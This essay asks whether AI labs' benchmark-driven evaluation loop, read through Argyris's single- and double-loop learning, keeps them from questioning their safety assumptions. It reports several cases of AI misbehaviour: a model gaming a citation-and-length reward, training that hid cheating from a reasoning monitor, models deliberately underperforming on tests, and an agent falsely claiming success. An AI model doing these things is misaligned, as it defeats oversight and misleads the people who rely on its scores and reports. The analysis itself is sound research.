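# Whether benchmark-driven development keeps AI labs from questioning their goals

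## Single-loop learning, double-loop learning and the evaluation loop at AI labs

Single-loop and double-loop learning are terms from organizational theory for two ways of responding to an error. In single-loop learning, people change what they do but keep the goals and assumptions that guided them. In double-loop learning, they first examine and change those goals or assumptions, then change what they do. Chris Argyris, who taught business and education at Harvard, developed the distinction with Donald Schön in the 1970s, mostly by studying companies.

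AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, learn about their errors mainly through tests. A lab trains a model, scores it, adjusts it and scores it again until somebody decides to release it. An evaluation, or eval, is any structured test of a model's abilities or behavior. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The question is whether this cycle of testing and adjustment keeps labs from reconsidering their assumptions about safety. This matters because labs use the same scores to help decide whether to release a model to the public. If a lab is wrong about what a score means, more testing of the same kind will make it more confident without making anyone safer.

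### What separates the two kinds of learning

Argyris, in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), illustrated single-loop and double-loop learning with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68°F is doing single-loop learning because it corrects the temperature without changing the setting. A thermostat that could ask why it was set to 68, and explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically, would be doing double-loop learning. Real thermostats can't do this, so a person has to change the setting, and needs a reason to do so.

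Single-loop learning can take a good deal of thought. Argyris and Schön (1996), in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, give the example of inspectors who report a defective product to engineers, who then rework the specifications and the production method. Marketing managers who miss a sales target may investigate why and develop a new strategy. All these people revise their beliefs, but they are still doing single-loop learning because the quality standard and the sales target stay the same.

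The standard and the target are governing variables, meaning values, goals or assumptions that actions are meant to satisfy. A family's rule that it must spend less than it earns each month is another, and the family will change supermarkets or cancel a holiday to keep to it. People can act on different governing variables from the ones they state. Argyris and Schön used "espoused theory" for the goals and rules people say they follow, and "theory-in-use" for those an observer could infer from their behavior. *Chris Argyris*, an overview on the education site infed.org, gives the example of a man who hurries out of the office and explains that a client has a crisis. His espoused theory is that clients in trouble come first. If he mostly leaves when the paperwork gets dull, his theory-in-use is to escape boredom.

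The gap between espoused theory and theory-in-use can be wide even among people who are sincere. Argyris described a team of management consultants who believed in continuous improvement. Their manager spent some three hours discussing his own mistakes and then asked about theirs. They blamed the client and their bosses, and the best suggestion anyone had was to promise less next time. Argyris attributed this to defensive routines, habits that spare people embarrassment and so prevent learning. An AI lab's published safety policy is its espoused theory, while its theory-in-use shows in how it acts when a test result threatens a launch date. A rewritten policy is therefore weak evidence of double-loop learning until the lab's behavior changes too.

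The boundary between single-loop and double-loop learning is blurry. Argyris and Schön's 1978 definition of double-loop learning included changes to an organization's policies as well as its norms and objectives. In 1996 they counted a changed assumption as single-loop learning if it concerned only the means to an unchanged goal. The broader 1978 definition is more useful for AI labs. Hardly any lab will renounce the value "release only safe models", so under the 1996 definition almost nothing a lab did about safety could count as double-loop learning. The current disputes are about the assumptions labs use to interpret that value, such as the belief that a model that passes the tests is safe.

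Double-loop learning is a neutral term. Argyris and Schön warned that the new values may be worse than the old ones. A lab that rethinks a safety rule has done double-loop learning whether it then drops the rule or tightens it.

### The evaluation loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT, describes the loop in detail. Developers start with a base model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, the training system rates the responses, and the model is adjusted to make the highly rated kind more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which at OpenAI cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behavior,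 and whether users like the response. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

OpenAI then scores the candidate model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality in offline evaluations, which it runs before any user sees the model and treats as "a proxy" for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk with the model at length, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, although in spring 2025 those that could do so dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI used tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress. If the candidate still looks good, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the model to a small number of users and compares it with the current one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

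After that, people decide whether to release the model. They monitor it in use and can go back to the earlier version if something is wrong. They turn what they learn into new evaluations, which the next candidate has to pass.

Much of this work produces scores that developers can improve in the next round. *Gemini*, the report on Google's first models of that name, describes running evaluations throughout training for "hill-climbing", which means making small changes that raise the score. Research culture also encourages this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous result. The number of tests has meanwhile grown. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers hacking, manipulation, loss of human control, and help with biological and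 chemical weapons, along with testing by outsiders and monitoring after launch.

A second round of tests does not amount to double-loop learning. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, copies the way developers work. Developers have a fast local loop of their own checks and a slower external loop of deployment, peer review or benchmark scores, which catches errors that the local checks miss. In the benchmark, an agent submits its work to a separate judge with hidden criteria and gets better at satisfying them, but it cannot change them.

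### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a developer scores a model on 100 questions, giving one point for each correct answer and one for each answer that cites a source. Rewarding citations seems reasonable because careful answers tend to be both correct and sourced. The model initially gets 60 answers right and cites a source in 20, for 80 points. Ten hours of work on correctness would raise the number of right answers to 80 and leave citations at 20, for 100 points. Ten hours of work on citations would raise citations to 70, but the padding would reduce the number of right answers to 50, for 120 points. A developer who chose by score would therefore pick the second version, which is worse because it gets 30 fewer answers right.

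Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right. The reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. Guessing would also score 50%, so the model had little legal skill to lose. Accuracy fell because most responses no longer included a proper answer line; the share that did dropped from 90% to 10.9%. Longer responses earned more reward, so they grew until they reached a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words), which cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A lab would be unlikely to use such a crude reward for a real product, so the experiment is better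 evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is.

A better measure withstands more optimization before it fails. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores reflect real quality early in training, but mostly reflect superficial features once training has pushed the model into unfamiliar kinds of output. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on the errors in the measure. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in real quality, the top scorers will mostly be the models that the measure overrates most.

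Google has reported a similar result. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the company's Gemini 4 Argon report on a small training run, not part of any product, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, mentions of cheating in that reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly level. Anyone judging by the written reasoning alone would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

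### Changing the model, the test or the goal

A lab that gets a bad result can change the model, the test, or the goal or assumption behind the test. The developers of the legal model, for example, could change the model by raising the length limit, or adding a reward for correct answers, and training it again. They could change the test if they decided that their exam was too easy to game. Sahoo and Shenk found that every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses passed a check for plausible form, so a tougher exam would check each name against a database of real cases. Or the developers could question the assumption that good marks on yes-or-no questions are evidence of a model's fitness to advise clients. If they rejected that assumption, they could allow the model only to prepare drafts for a lawyer, and a good result would then mean something different.

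If a lab believes that a passing score means a safe model, it is still applying that belief when it replaces an inadequate exam with a harder one. Outsiders can easily mistake the new exam for a change in the belief, because both look like self-criticism. The lab admits that the old measure was poor, and staff put real work into a better one.

Labs can also now build new benchmarks quickly. With *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a system in which AI agents build benchmarks, researchers had a working set of 40 tasks within an hour. It was a decent test, since when they gave a coding agent a sabotage add-on that made it edit nothing and then claim success, the pass rate fell to 0% and the grader identified the false claim every time. However, the system accepts a benchmark only if it ranks models in the order the researchers expect, from strongest to weakest. The researchers acknowledge that this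 order is an assumption, and that requiring it could exclude tasks on which a weaker model really is better. A lab could therefore build a new benchmark every hour this way without changing the ranking it started with.

Sometimes, though, a new test does come from a new goal. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on AI evaluation, uses the thermostat analogy and adds a third loop for the question "Who defines comfort?" It places reworking a benchmark to include more plural baselines in that third loop, because this reopens the values built into the benchmark. To tell whether a new test reflects a new goal, one has to know why the lab changed the test and what the lab would now do differently with a result.

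### Four assumptions about safety

The most basic assumption behind labs' safety work is that good scores mean safe behavior in use. OpenAI concedes a gap between the two by using the word "proxy". Labs still have to rely on the scores when deciding whether to release a model, because they can't observe its future conversations.

Labs also assume that tests will reveal dangerous abilities in time, and their safety frameworks depend on this assumption. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. It may set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, recounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged in its first framework to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place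 before reaching the next level. Such a pledge is only as reliable as the test for that level. The right test may not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability came later. A model might also recognize a test and do badly on purpose, and Google's 2026 report has a section on this possibility under biological and chemical weapons.

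Testers also assume that testing is itself safe, and that whatever the model does will stay inside the test. To learn the worst that a model can do, they have to get it to try, which can mean giving it tools and a target and removing safeguards that ordinary users would encounter.

Finally, labs assume that they should keep building while their rivals do. The argument is that if a careful lab stops, less careful ones will set the pace and the world will be no safer. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In the introduction to the April version, Anthropic describes itself as part of an ecosystem in which the risks to society also depend on others' actions. No test score can refute the assumption, because even if a result shows that a model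 is dangerous, the lab can still reply that somebody else would have built it.

### Why a lab might leave its assumptions alone

One explanation is that measurement itself discourages labs from questioning their goals. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, wrote that companies design their information and quality-control systems for single-loop learning, and that most organizations, often without realizing it, create systems that suppress double-loop learning. This happens partly because top managers cannot follow every case and need abstract, quantitative reports of results. Such reports, which include tables of benchmark scores, leave out the processes behind the results and the intuitions of people close to the work. Argyris also found that professionals who had rarely failed were bad at learning from failure, and a lab whose scores rise with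 every model has had little practice at it. If he was right, labs should keep responding to evidence against an assumption by repairing the model or the test rather than questioning the assumption. One weakness in his evidence, noted in *Chris Argyris*, is that he and his associates did the vast bulk of the research on his models of behavior. All of his work also predates today's labs.

Measurement could just as well prompt a lab to question its goals. People need an expectation before anything can surprise them, and a score gives them a precise one. Argyris and Schön describe a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. To sell some of the division's inventions, the firm would have had to move from making intermediate materials to making consumer products, with new marketing and a much faster pace. Its managers wanted both growth and predictability, and until then they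 had not seen that the two could conflict. The conflict grew worse as the division became more successful. A lab that tests rigorously may likewise get a result that neither retraining nor a new benchmark can resolve. If measurement does have this effect, changes of goal should closely follow surprising results, though they need not always do so. The chemical firm's managers might have found a line of research that suited the existing business, which Argyris and Schön class as a single-loop solution, or the chief executive might have overruled those who disagreed, which they do not class as learning.

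The remaining possibility is that competition sets labs' goals and the tests have little influence on them. People at a lab may question its direction freely but conclude that one company cannot act on the answer alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of Anthropic's revised policy, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that his earlier work on if-then commitments (promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability) had always relied on policy action, not on companies holding back voluntarily. If competition is the cause, labs' goals should change when rivals or governments act, whatever the test results.

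The effects of measurement and competition on labs' willingness to question their goals are hard to separate, because developers use the same public benchmark scores to track their own models and compare them with rivals'. Comparing safety tests with coding benchmarks can help, since fewer customers choose a model by its rank on safety tests. If measurement itself discourages questioning, labs should be as slow to doubt their safety tests as their coding benchmarks. They should doubt safety tests more readily if competition is the cause, except when doing so would delay a release.

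## Companies whose reporting systems hid their errors

Studying companies from the inside led Argyris to think that measurement discourages questioning. At one corporation, managers softened the bad news about a failing product until their superiors could not tell how bad it was. At a newspaper, executives introduced a better reporting system and found that it made their worst problem harder to deal with.

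### Product X

In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations*, a 1977 *Harvard Business Review* article, Argyris described a corporation that lost over $100 million on what he called Product X. At least five people knew the product was in serious trouble six years before the company dropped it. Three ran plants and struggled with the production problems every day. The other two worked in marketing and had realized that fixing those problems would cost so much that the product could no longer sell at a competitive price.

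Only someone who saw both groups' figures could tell that the company was wrong to assume it could make the product at a price customers would pay. Viewed separately, high production costs look like a problem for the plants to solve, and weak sales look like a problem for marketing.

The five did not report the problem at once, because they hoped that hard work would save the product. When it didn't, they wrote carefully worded memos, because top managers were praising Product X as a leader in its field and did not welcome bad news that came without a remedy. Middle managers still found the memos too blunt. They had done the studies that led the company to make the product, so the memos cast doubt on their own work. They wanted time to check the gloomy forecasts and find something hopeful to send with them. Once convinced, they released the news gradually and cut the memos heavily. They could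 justify the cuts because some executives had said that a good memo fits on one page.

Top managers could be misinformed without anyone lying. They learned that there was a problem, but not how serious it was, and they thought their staff had it under control. They kept praising the product, partly to protect its funding, and ordered studies of difficulties that the plant managers had already described. The plant managers could not understand this, and they wrote less often and in milder terms, which top managers could easily have mistaken for progress.

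Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, recalled what seems to be the same case and added that major facilities closed because of the error. Managers at every level had "rounded out" the sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting the people at the top too much and to cover themselves. To do both, a warning had to be mild enough not to alarm anyone when it was written but explicit enough for the managers to point to later. The company's files could therefore contain a warning that no executive had recognized as one.

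Argyris and Schön argued more broadly in *Organizational Learning II* (1996) that an organization can know less than its members do. Social workers may know that a category such as "dysfunctional families" misses what matters about their clients, while their agency keeps using it. Sometimes a mistake becomes "too big to admit", and the organization stays on a course that all its members think is foolish. Product X had not reached that stage, because the people with the power to stop it still believed in it.

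### The newspaper

Top managers at the newspaper knew that their rivalry, in which any gain for one was a loss for another, was a problem. Most of them thought it would fade once they had a clear organizational structure and a tighter financial information system. Argyris doubted it, but he helped them find technical advice. A year after the new structure and system were in place, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the financial system. The managers who had most loudly opposed working on the rivalry directly now admitted that the system had not reduced it. They also said it had become less likely that anyone could deal with it.

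Suppose two department heads are fighting over staff. Before the reform, everyone can see the fight. Afterwards, each has a budget, and they argue about which department should bear a shared cost. An accountant can settle that argument by changing a formula, but next month the department heads will argue about another cost. The fight now looks like bookkeeping, so anyone who calls it a fight seems to be making a technical matter personal.

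The evidence for Argyris's version is weak. In his article on information systems, he did not specify which errors went away and which stayed, and he had no similar newspaper without the new system for comparison. He had also predicted the disappointing result. The managers' admission is stronger evidence because it went against what they had argued for, although we have only his account of it.

The newspaper was the *New York Times*. Lerner's *The Accidental Press Critic* (2018) recounts that Argyris received unprecedented access in the late 1960s and found the paper the most unchangeable organization he had ever worked with. The paper abandoned the idea of adopting his reforms. Argyris disguised the paper in his 1974 book, but a journalism review identified it. Executives had been uneasy about the study from the start. John Oakes, the editorial page editor, said in Columbia University's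 oral history *John B. Oakes* that he had thought it a mistake to let Argyris in. Lerner told Harrison (2018), in the interview *Kevin M. Lerner*, that another executive asked to appear under one letter in the first half of the book and a different letter in the second.

Three decades later, in 2003, the *Times* discovered that a reporter, Jayson Blair, had been inventing and plagiarizing stories for months, despite repeated warnings from colleagues. Everette Dennis, a professor of media industries, argued in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2005* (2005) that the paper still had many of the faults Argyris had described, even with different people in charge. Dennis himself blamed hubris, saying that people at the *Times* thought they were at the top of their profession and had little to learn from anyone. He already knew Argyris's diagnosis when he looked for those faults, so his account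 is weak confirmation of it. An internal committee rejected the idea that Blair alone was to blame. The paper then appointed a public editor, an outsider with a column for criticizing it, and ended that role in 2017.

### Model I and Model II

Argyris traced both failures to the way people behave when a subject is threatening. In the usual pattern, which he called Model I, people try to achieve their own purpose, win, hide negative feelings and appear rational. They steer the conversation, treat their own view as obvious and leave embarrassing facts unstated. Under Model II, people try to get valid information and let others make a free and informed choice that they will commit to. They still argue for their views, but they give the evidence and ask others to test it. *Chris Argyris* reports his finding that most people say they believe in Model II, but nearly all of those he studied acted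 on Model I.

Argyris's main demonstration was an exercise about a senior executive, Y, who has to tell an older colleague, X, that his work has fallen below standard. Y tells X that he seems to have a chip on his shoulder and refuses to discuss his past grievances. Argyris showed Y's remarks to the 15 top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, including its chief executive. They judged Y blunt and insensitive, and said such treatment makes people defensive and stops them from learning. Argyris pointed out that telling Y this would also be blunt and insensitive. They replied that they would never say it to his face, and one explained, "we're too smart to say what we think."

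Argyris then had them write out the conversation they would have with Y. Five criticized him directly, in much the way they had objected to. The other ten hid their verdict and began with leading questions meant to get Y to reach it himself. This would probably have left him wondering what the questions were for. None of the 15 openly checked whether the verdict was right. Argyris reported the same result in 27 groups, with just under 1,000 people in all.

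When whole organizations work like this, the habits become defensive routines, as with the careful memos about Product X. Each manager was protecting his superior from a shock and himself from blame, and could not say so, because the protection worked only if nobody mentioned it. Argyris found staff keeping "j.i.c. files", short for "just in case" the superiors ask. He thought people in such organizations still correct errors they know about when nobody has much to fear from their discovery. They also correct a threatening error once hiding it becomes more dangerous than admitting it.

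### Local and distant information

Defensive routines explain why people hold back bad news. Argyris also thought that information changes as it moves up a company, even if everyone is honest.

People close to the work use what he called local information, which is concrete and deals with particular cases and the processes behind results. A foreman knows that a certain machine jams on humid days, and he knows much else that he could not write down. Top managers can't use information like this for a whole company, because it is private and hard to compare between plants. Relying on it would also make it hard for them to treat employees fairly. They need distant information, which is abstract and quantitative, follows public rules and deals with results.

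Suppose a company allows its plants to reject up to 2% of the parts they make. Head office can't follow every part, so it asks for the rejection rate and steps in only if the rate is too high. One plant reports 6%. Head office now knows how large the gap is and who is responsible for it, so it tells the plant manager to close it. It can't see from the figure that the parts crack because the design calls for the wrong plastic. The foreman described this in an account of the individual failures, but the plant reported only the percentage. The manager could report the design flaw, but he has just missed the standard and would seem to be making excuses, so he hires more inspectors instead. If the rate falls to 2%, head office will conclude that the system works, and the company will go on making a badly designed part.

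Distant information therefore suits single-loop correction. It shows precisely how far a result is from the goal but leaves out most of the evidence that could show the goal or the design to be wrong. A persistent gap can still reveal a problem with the goal, but people may spend years trying to close the gap first.

The two levels can also make each other worse. Employees know that their superiors judge them by figures that leave out their circumstances, and they have little chance to challenge those figures. Some withhold information or doctor it. Management responds with a more detailed and tamper-proof system, which employees take as distrust, and they become even more guarded. Argyris mentioned cases in which employees watched an information system produce errors and let the costs mount. He saw the same pattern between regulators and builders. Regulators who distrust builders write more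 rules instead of discussing the distrust, and the rules can drive out the honest builders while the dishonest ones find new ways to cheat.

Argyris wanted companies to keep using distant information. He thought the conflict between the two kinds of information was built into large organizations, and he knew of no research that would let him recommend a way of handling it.

### Scores and transcripts at AI labs

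A benchmark score fits nearly every part of Argyris's description of distant information. It is a number, it measures results, and people who had no hand in the test can compare it across models and over time. However, many of the people who read scores at an AI lab are engineers who can also read the model's responses themselves, so they don't depend on a manager's memo. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with the legal model, the reward rose while accuracy collapsed, but anyone who read a few dozen responses would have noticed that most of them had no proper answer line. Labs also have staff whose job is to talk with a model before its release. In these respects, labs are better placed to notice errors than the makers of Product X were.

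Still, a transcript gives an engineer less local knowledge than the foreman gets by opening the machine to see why it jams. The engineer can read a bad response but has to guess at the process inside the model that produced it. The model's written reasoning helps only if it is accurate, and in the Google training run described earlier, mentions of cheating fell while signs of cheating rose. There are also far too many responses to read them all, so engineers read a sample and depend on the score for the rest.

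The people who read responses may not be the ones who decide on a release. An engineer who thinks a model has become evasive has only a private impression, which is hard to compare with last month's. The person who decides will see that impression next to a table of scores, most of them better than the previous model's. Argyris's account seems to fit labs best here. The warning can lose force even if the engineer isn't afraid of the boss, because beside the scores it looks like opinion rather than evidence.

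Softening would also take another form, because software computes the scores but people choose which tests to run, which results go in the summary and how low a score has to be to count as a failure. If Argyris was right, they will make these choices most protectively when a result threatens somebody. A poor mathematics score threatens hardly anyone, and the lab can respond by training the model further. Evidence that a safety test can't be trusted is much more awkward, because it reflects badly on the people who built the test and on everyone who relied on it to approve earlier models. A lab could therefore be very slow to doubt its safety tests even if it is very quick to correct its mathematics scores.

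### Objections to the theory

Argyris and his associates did most of the research on Model I and Model II. This matters more than usual because the results depend heavily on the researcher's judgment of whether a remark counts as controlling or as open to challenge. The exercise with X and Y also makes inconsistency hard to avoid, since it asks people to criticize someone for being critical. When Argyris invited readers to write up a difficult conversation they had had, he told them that if his theory was correct, anything they wrote would fit their theory-in-use. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any answer can be read as consistent with it. In his favor, he asked readers whose responses to the exercise differed from his sample's to mail them to him, and the executives he taught did come to accept that they had contradicted themselves.

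The theory also explains too little about differences between organizations. If nearly everyone acts on Model I, then Model I can't explain why the *Times* was harder to change than the other places Argyris had worked. The cause must be something else, such as the paper's prestige or its control by one family. The infed overview, *Chris Argyris*, also suggests that a strict choice between two models may hide useful arrangements in between.

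Argyris concentrated on how individuals and groups behave and said much less about structure and power. Critics cited in the overview see organizations as coalitions whose goals result from bargaining between interest groups. On that view, the middle managers in the Product X case were defending their standing, and childhood habits of saving face had little to do with it. A company could get better information by changing who reports to whom, for example by letting plant managers report their findings directly to top management. In reply, Argyris observed that companies put their quality-control checks in small organizations, which soon develop the same problems as the units they check. This is a good reason to doubt that changing reporting lines would be enough, but it does not show that the change would make no difference.

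He said even less about markets. The losses on Product X eventually gave top managers a reason to drop it, even though the memos were mild. An AI lab that releases a model because of a mistaken belief about safety may get no such correction, because the model can still sell very well. And if a rival is about to release something similar, managers who discuss every doubt openly, as Model II recommends, may still go ahead with their own release.

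## How researchers measure the questioning of goals

Argyris inferred people's goals from their behavior, which relied heavily on his judgment. Most later researchers have instead used questionnaires, with the same items for everyone and results in figures that others can check. However, questionnaires record what people believe about themselves, and Argyris's main finding was that such beliefs are often wrong.

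*Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) reviewed 128 studies of double-loop learning published between 1974 and 2021. Forty-five of them aimed mainly to detect or measure it. Of these, 24 used surveys alone, eight used interviews alone, and only five combined observation with surveys or interviews. The other eight relied on reports and other texts, and four of those also used interviews.

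The 45 studies also measured different things. Nineteen mainly measured changes in how people worked, and 13 measured changes in what they believed. The other 13 measured improvements in problem solving or in the analysis of root causes. Caceres Auqui and Furlan think these improvements may help bring about double-loop learning but don't show that it has happened. Hardly any of the researchers explained why their measure suited the definition, so two studies that report double-loop learning may have found different things.

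### Asking people about their assumptions

Argyris warned that if researchers ask people which values and assumptions guide their actions, people will describe their espoused theory, because most don't know that they act on a different one. For example, the man who leaves the office when the paperwork gets dull would probably sincerely tell a researcher that clients in trouble come first.

Follow-up interviews don't show whether managers' survey answers are accurate. Chaston, Badger and Sadler‐Smith (2000) surveyed small manufacturers and found that those who cultivated relationships with their customers tended to be double-loop learners. These firms also rated themselves as more competent in some areas of management, and telephone interviews supported these ratings. Such interviews can only show that managers describe their firms consistently, which they might do even if the descriptions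 were wrong.

The wording of the items also matters. Researchers use a scale for "team reflexivity", meaning how far a team reflects on its objectives, strategies and processes. The scale, which goes back to 16 items by Carter and West, comes close to measuring double-loop learning. *Humble Leadership and Team Innovation* used six items, which people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). One is "The team often reviews its objectives." Others concern whether members regularly discuss how effective the team is, often discuss their methods, and "talk about different ways in which we can reach our objectives."

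A team that never questions its goals could truthfully rate itself 5 on most of these items. Discussing methods, effectiveness and different routes to an objective is single-loop learning if the objective stays fixed. Only the item about reviewing objectives is about the goals themselves, but a sales team that meets every quarter to check whether it has hit its targets might still agree with it completely.

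The researchers measured the reliability of the six items with Cronbach's alpha and reported a value of 0.81. Values near 1 mean that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. *How does team reflexivity affect new generation employee cooperative behavior in China?* (2025) reports 0.89 for a five-item version. These are good results, but they show only that the answers are consistent. Members who think too highly of their team will probably overrate it on every item.

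The 2025 study also averaged members' answers into a team score. The researchers checked how closely members agreed, but an average can still hide the answer of the person who knows most. If four members of a team rate it 5 and the fifth rates it 1, the average is 4.2. At the company that made Product X, the fifth member might have been a plant manager.

Surveys can still show which team questions its goals most if every team exaggerates by about the same amount, but some teams may exaggerate more than others. *Humble Leadership and Team Innovation* used other people's ratings of each leader's humility, because humble people tend to underrate their own humility and less humble people tend to overrate theirs. Similarly, a team that argues openly may know how much it still avoids discussing and rate its questioning a 3, while a team that avoids every awkward subject gives itself a 5.

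Sitar, Pahor and Škerlavaj (2018), in *Learning-structure fit part II*, surveyed 90 employees in 12 units of a multinational corporation. Those who saw their work as less formal, standardized and specialized reported more double-loop learning. If this result holds up, it would matter a great deal for AI labs, because it would fit the idea that a fixed testing routine discourages questioning. However, the employees described both their work and their learning, and someone who likes to feel independent might describe the job as loosely structured and themselves as questioning. Simonin (2017), in *N-loop learning*, found that technology firms with more double-loop learning in their alliances had also learned more about how to collaborate. That result also comes from a survey, and managers who are proud of their alliances may rate them highly on both measures.

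### Watching people at work

Observation gives better evidence of what people do. Mazur, McCreery and Chen (2012), in *Quality Improvement in Hospitals*, studied 63 nurses and six pharmacy technicians who delivered medication in a community hospital. The hospital used the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which staff plan a change, try it, check the result, act on it and start again. The cycle resembles the evaluation loop at AI labs. Over two years, the researchers shadowed staff for two to eight hours at a time. The staff knew that someone was watching them deliver medication, but may not have known that the researchers were interested in how they made improvements.

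The researchers identified 504 instances of what they called improvement behavior, 106 of which involved a defect, such as missing supplies. One nurse who lacked supplies searched the department for them and never reported the shortage. The researchers called this quick fixing, and it accounted for 94 of the 106 instances. Another nurse who lacked supplies dealt with the immediate problem, then reported it and started working to prevent it from happening again. Staff responded this way in only 12 instances.

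The other 398 instances involved no defect. Staff followed the standard procedure 272 times and took a shortcut 102 times. One nurse, for example, tried to dispense medication for two patients at once, which hospital policy forbade, so that both would get it on time. In the remaining 24 instances, staff tried to make a lasting improvement although nothing was obviously broken.

Mazur and colleagues counted the 12 and the 24 as double-loop learning, for a total of 36 out of 504, or 7.1%. Caceres Auqui and Furlan report 26, which would be 5.2%, but the counts in the original paper add up to 36. The share also depends on what counts as an opportunity to learn. It was 11.3% when there was a defect and 6.0% when there wasn't.

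These figures are good evidence that the staff seldom went beyond the immediate problem, even though all of them had at least a basic grasp of a method for doing so. They are much weaker evidence about whether the staff questioned their goals. The nurse who reported the shortage and the nurse who didn't both wanted to have supplies when they needed them. The nurse who reported it had found a more lasting way to get them, which is single-loop learning by Argyris and Schön's definition. Caceres Auqui and Furlan object to counting a move from firefighting to root-cause analysis as double-loop learning unless there is evidence that an assumption changed. If Mazur and colleagues had applied that test, their share might have been far below 7%.

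The researchers could also have missed some questioning of goals. Nurses don't set most of a hospital's goals, and managers may have revised some of those goals in meetings that the researchers didn't attend.

The study can't show whether Plan-Do-Check-Act discouraged questioning, because the researchers had no similar hospital without the cycle for comparison. The staff gave other explanations: all of them complained of low staffing and pressure to be productive, and 54 of the 63 nurses mentioned a lack of feedback. One person compared reporting errors to "reporting to a black box." Under any improvement method, people who are short of time and never hear what happened to their last report have little reason to write another.

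Practice with a routine might even make people better at questioning it. In *Lean production integration adaptable to dynamic conditions*, Stålberg and Fundin (2018) describe a long-running case study of lean production, a method of continuous improvement. One of its principles is just-in-time delivery, in which parts arrive only when needed, but companies may have to compromise on this when conditions change. They found that organizations with more mature lean production were better at adapting because they had learned how to learn and experiment, skills that less mature organizations lacked.

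Caceres Auqui and Furlan take this to mean that mature lean production leads to more double-loop learning. Stålberg and Fundin themselves make the weaker claim that maturity is linked to adaptability, and they recommend a transition "from mainly single-loop learning to double-loop learning." A company that keeps extra parts for a month because a supplier is unreliable has adapted, but its managers may still believe that all stock is waste. Maturity also may not be the cause, since companies that already learn well may find lean production easier to master.

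The hospital study doesn't contradict the idea that maturity helps. Of the 63 nurses, 48 had difficulty using the improvement tools and methods, so the hospital may not have been very mature in this sense. AI labs have had intensive practice with their evaluation loop. That practice should make them good at questioning the loop if maturity helps, but it may have made them worse at it if Argyris was right that such systems suppress double-loop learning.

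Mitchell, Curtis and Davidson (2012), in *Can triple bottom line reporting become a cycle for “double loop” learning*, looked more directly for changes in goals. They worked with an irrigation company that used triple bottom line reporting, which covers social and environmental results as well as financial ones. The company had strong reasons to reconsider its goals, because over-allocation of irrigation water was about to cause a crisis across its river basin. The researchers had good access to people in the company. Of the 13 studies in the review that looked mainly for changed beliefs, theirs was the only one whose main evidence came from observation.

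According to Caceres Auqui and Furlan, Mitchell and colleagues used two criteria for double-loop learning: whether the company's espoused assumptions, values or mission had changed, and whether it systematically questioned and re-evaluated its goals. They found little evidence of it. The company achieved some "small wins" but didn't connect what it had learned with its plans for the future. This negative result is quite convincing because the first criterion was lenient. A company could meet it by rewriting its mission statement without changing anything it does.

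New measurements therefore did not lead this company to rethink its goals, despite the looming crisis. But Mitchell and colleagues studied only one company, which might have questioned its goals just as rarely without the reports. Their study and the hospital study fit both the theory that routines suppress questioning and the simpler explanation that questioning is rare everywhere.

### Three questions for judging a case

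Caceres Auqui and Furlan define double-loop learning as a change in the assumptions that govern people's behavior and a resulting change in their conduct. Researchers often leave out one of these two components. Of the 24 mainly theoretical studies in the review, eight defined double-loop learning by changed thinking alone and two by changed conduct alone.

When an organization claims to have learned from an error, researchers can ask which assumption its people examined, whether that assumption changed, and whether their conduct changed with it.

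Suppose a company sells an AI model that gives legal advice, and assumes that a model with good exam marks is fit to advise clients. Then a client loses a case because the model invented a precedent. To answer the first question, a researcher has to find an assumption definite enough to be wrong, such as the company's assumption about exam marks. "We take accuracy seriously" is too vague, because the company could go on saying it whatever happened.

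The company might examine the assumption and decide to keep it, perhaps because the client had used an old version of the model that did badly in the exam. The company would then have questioned the assumption without double-loop learning, which by definition requires a change. The second question therefore needs a separate answer, and a "no" doesn't necessarily mean the company did anything wrong.

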